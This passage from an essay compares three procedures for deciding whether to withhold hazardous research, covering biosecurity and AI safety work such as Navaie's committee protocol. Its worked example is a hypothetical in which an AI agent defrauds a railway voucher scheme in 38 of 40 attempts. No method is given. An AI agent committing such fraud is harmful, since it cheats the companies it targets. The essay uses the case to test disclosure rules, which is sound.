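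James Diggans of Twist, who worked on Microsoft's DNA-screening study, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence, because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and "more formal norms" for deciding which are significant.

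Evidence could not easily settle the disagreement, because nobody could safely test the redesigned proteins and show that a worried reviewer was wrong.

EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed fairly easily about its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction probably reduces arguments about far-fetched dangers, but it could also exclude real dangers that develop later, as the danger from publishing the smallpox genome did.

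Cautious reviewers sometimes deserve extra weight, because publication is irreversible and the harm may be very large. But their caution should come from knowledge of the hazard, not just from temperament. One way to check is to have reviewers score the risk separately before they discuss it. If five reviewers give scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, the median is 2, but a rule that requires everyone's agreement would follow the 5. The reviewer who chose 5 should explain why, and the others can then revise their scores. A specialist who has noticed a real danger should be able to persuade at least some of them.

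### Three procedures

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles for biology: anticipate hazards before doing the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. To apply the first principle, researchers ask what the result would add to what is already widely available. Information is especially hazardous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment. Researchers should also consider whether technology will soon make the result easier to misuse. If they are unsure how hazardous it is, they should lean towards caution, since underestimating a hazard is usually worse than overestimating it.

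Funders could apply the first principle when they read proposals, but they don't yet have complete guidance. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) helps them screen biology projects, but its procedure for work done entirely on a computer, which would include most threat pathways, was still under development in January 2026.

The second procedure comes from the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) turns the assessment into two forms. Researchers submit the first with their proposal, and it usually takes less than half an hour. It covers possible hazards, who might exploit them, how to reduce them and what benefits the research might bring. If the project is approved, researchers complete the second form, which takes about an hour, within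 eight weeks of starting and no later than halfway through the project. They complete both forms again before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

The second form leads to a verdict in five steps:

1. The researchers answer four questions about the likelihood of misuse on a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Another four answers, from a section on how well people could prevent, detect or trace misuse, receive consequence scores from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
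2. They average each set of scores.
3. They convert the averages into "anchored" scores.
4. They find the matching square on a five-by-five matrix, which gives a risk group.
5. They look up the recommendation for that group.

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous material, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
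| Critical | Do not do the research |

The organisation's leaders decide what to leave out. They can convene a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises. The matrix doesn't bind the leaders either, because they also consider the researchers' written answers and the expected benefits.

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University designed the third procedure for AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a committee has to justify each decision to withhold something. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. The members complete and sign a template with five parts:

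1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the harm is and how large it could be
3. whether redaction, managed access or another measure could reduce the risk
4. how much to release, on a four-level scale: everything, a redacted version, access for vetted people, or release after a delay
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A missing part is a reason to reject the restriction. The committee then publishes a log entry listing the level of release, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee is not independent enough, or that the restriction should not continue after the review date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

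### The umbrella fraud under each procedure

Suppose thirty railways now run the umbrella scheme, all with the same check question about the flag. A researcher at a small institute builds a copy of the scheme and finds that an AI agent defrauds it in 38 of 40 attempts. The draft paper includes the outline of the steps, the trick with the flag and the agent's code. Each railway could change its question within a month.

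Under Lewis and colleagues' principles, the researcher starts by asking who gains from each part, and so writes privately to the railways first. Once the railways change the question, the flag is of little use to fraudsters, but other companies can still learn from the story not to ask questions whose answers are public.

Suppose the scores under the RAND framework are 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, a pair that Atanda and colleagues use as an example. This pair falls in the intermediate group, so the institute can publish immediately if it leaves out the method and sensitive data. Its leaders could also decide to warn the railways, but the standard recommendation for this group doesn't include a warning.

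Under Navaie's protocol, the researcher finds an independent safety reviewer and a fraud expert. They would probably agree to publish a redacted paper, let vetted testers use the code, and reconsider the flag in, say, two months.

| | Lewis and colleagues | Atanda and colleagues | Navaie's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the steps | Publish after the railways change the question | Publish now | Publish now |
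| The flag | Tell the railways now and the public after the change | Leave out | Leave out, then reconsider in two months |
| The agent's code | Give to the railways for testing | Leave out | Give to vetted testers |
| Public record of what is missing | Not required | Not required | Required |

Other verdicts are possible, but the differences between these have clear causes. Lewis and colleagues compare what each side gains, so the order in which people learn things matters a lot. Atanda and colleagues mainly measure the size of the risk, which helps the institute decide how much to withhold but not when to release it. They schedule no further review after the final forms, so the flag could stay secret long after every railway has changed its question. Navaie puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something, and the decision comes up for review.

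Fraudsters can learn from a public log entry that a published account of a voucher fraud is missing a step worth looking for. The committee could describe the material more vaguely, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the restriction is too broad.

The procedures diverge further if half the railways ignore the letter. Misuse would then be harder to prevent, which would probably raise the consequence score in the RAND framework and favour more secrecy. A software researcher would treat the railways' inaction as a reason to set a deadline and publish. Lewis and colleagues' principles could support either choice, depending on whether publicity would hurry the railways more than it helped the fraudsters. Navaie's committee would at least have to revisit the question on the review date.

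### Secrecy that suits the people who choose it

A serious objection to all three procedures is that people can call information hazardous when they want to withhold it for other reasons. A researcher may want to hide weak evidence, and a company may want to hide a failure. In a comment on Crawford and colleagues' forum post, Gregory Lewis wrote that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion in biosecurity. People also stay quiet because a subject is politically sensitive or because a clumsy statement could alienate powerful institutions. These may be good reasons, but they need a different justification. An outsider who is told only that something is an "information hazard" can't tell which reason applies.

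Navaie's signed template and public log require a committee to name a plausible attacker and take responsibility for its decision. But the protocol lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert where the relevant knowledge is proprietary. The company must still include a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe and for claims used to justify releasing a model. For less important claims, the exception weakens the committee where a conflict of interest is most likely.

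The RAND framework gives outsiders less protection because the organisation that did the research makes every decision internally. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions keep internal records and consider publishing anonymised case summaries or overall statistics. These would at least show how often an organisation withholds its work.

### Checking a claim with a piece missing

Navaie separates the evidence for a claim from the means of causing harm, so that readers can check a redacted paper. He compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. The umbrella researcher could publish the 38 successes in 40 attempts, the rules for counting a success, and a description of the copied scheme.

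Readers would still have to trust the researcher's numbers. An independent tester with access to the code could repeat the experiment and publish the result without the details. A hash commitment could show that the tester received the original code, but not that the code works. Navaie wants a lottery to choose which of the most important safety claims receive independent checks, so that researchers can't steer checkers towards their best results.

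Such checks seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person classified the papers, and with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 28%. Independent checks could therefore be more common than the pilot suggests, but they are probably not the norm.

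Public claims about misuse can be wrong too, and readers can correct them only if they can see the evidence. Atanda and colleagues write that open literature "entirely" guided al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. But Zawahiri's message, described earlier, shows he was already looking for a specialist to hire. Anyone can notice the conflict because both documents are public. If the RAND paper had cited a confidential source, readers would have had to accept the claim or ignore it.

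### Expiry dates and appeals

Withheld details shouldn't be released automatically on the review date, because the hazard may have grown in the meantime. But a committee could renew every restriction without much thought. Requiring the committee to state what has changed since the last review would make this harder, as would replacing some members each time.

Appeals are similarly limited because the challenger can see the log entry but not the withheld material, which makes it easier to argue that the committee lacked independence than that it misjudged the danger. The new committee hearing the appeal therefore has to examine the material itself. Navaie also allows appeals only against restrictions. Someone who thinks a planned release is too dangerous cannot appeal, and an appeal after publication would come too late. A short pause between the decision and the release would give reviewers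 who disagreed time to ask for a second opinion.

### Newcomers and outsiders

Secrecy also makes a field harder to enter. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours recalled that even defining the problem was surprisingly difficult when they started working in biosecurity. Newcomers can't learn good judgement from decisions that nobody explains, and Crawford and colleagues describe people ending discussions by calling something an information hazard, then refusing to say why because the explanation might be hazardous too.

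Secrecy also means that fewer people might notice a mistake. Crawford and colleagues give an example from the early 1970s, when a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist warned her supervisor that the virus caused tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. A stricter secrecy rule might have prevented that conversation.

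Lewis replied that the main obstacle for newcomers is often a lack of experience. Biosecurity is a mature field where people have already tried many of the obvious ideas, and beginners can do damage without meaning to. This is a reason to give newcomers guidance. The anonymised summaries that Atanda and colleagues suggest would help by showing them what kinds of material experts withhold and why.

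People outside large organisations also need someone to consult. Another 80,000 Hours expert said that government contractors have a guide for classifying newly discovered vulnerabilities, and wanted something similar for other researchers. A student working alone would struggle to recruit Navaie's committee, but a funder or university could keep a list of people willing to serve at short notice.

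### Do risk scores help?

Numerical scores can make guesses look like measurements, and averaging them can hide an unlikely step. On the RAND scale, where 1 means "almost no chance", two answers of 1 and two of 5 average 3, the same as four answers of 3. But if an attack requires all four things to happen, a single 1 should make the whole attack unlikely.

The categories are also very broad. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can receive the same likelihood score. For a harm that would cost £100 million, the expected loss is £10,000 at a 0.01% chance and £1 million at a 1% chance. They advise particular care with unlikely but severe events, and recommend comparing expected losses directly where possible.

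Scores are still useful for revealing disagreement. If one reviewer gives a likelihood of 2 and another gives 5, they can look for the assumption behind the difference. Without scores, both might describe the risk as "significant" and never notice that they disagree. An organisation that records each reviewer's score, and not only the average, can still see those disagreements at the next review.

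### Has anyone tested these procedures?

Nobody has shown that any of these procedures leads to less harm or better decisions about publication. Lewis and colleagues illustrate their principles with the same past cases that helped them develop those principles. RAND tried out its questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects, but Atanda and colleagues don't report whether different people reached the same verdicts.

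Navaie tested a different part of his proposal, a system for scoring how well papers meet his research standards. He scored eight alignment papers, and a second person scored three of them and agreed with him on 83% of the scores. This doesn't test the committee, the template or the appeals, and he describes the whole proposal as "not a validated intervention". He suggests that a conference, funder or laboratory try it with one group of projects and compare them with a group under the existing rules.

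An easier first test would be to give several panels the same twenty invented cases, as harmless as the umbrella fraud, and have each panel use one of the procedures. If panels using the same procedure often disagreed, that procedure's verdicts would depend too much on who was on the panel. Consistent verdicts could still be wrong, so some cases should be disguised versions of old disputes, such as the one over the botulinum toxin paper, where later evidence showed whether the secrecy was justified.
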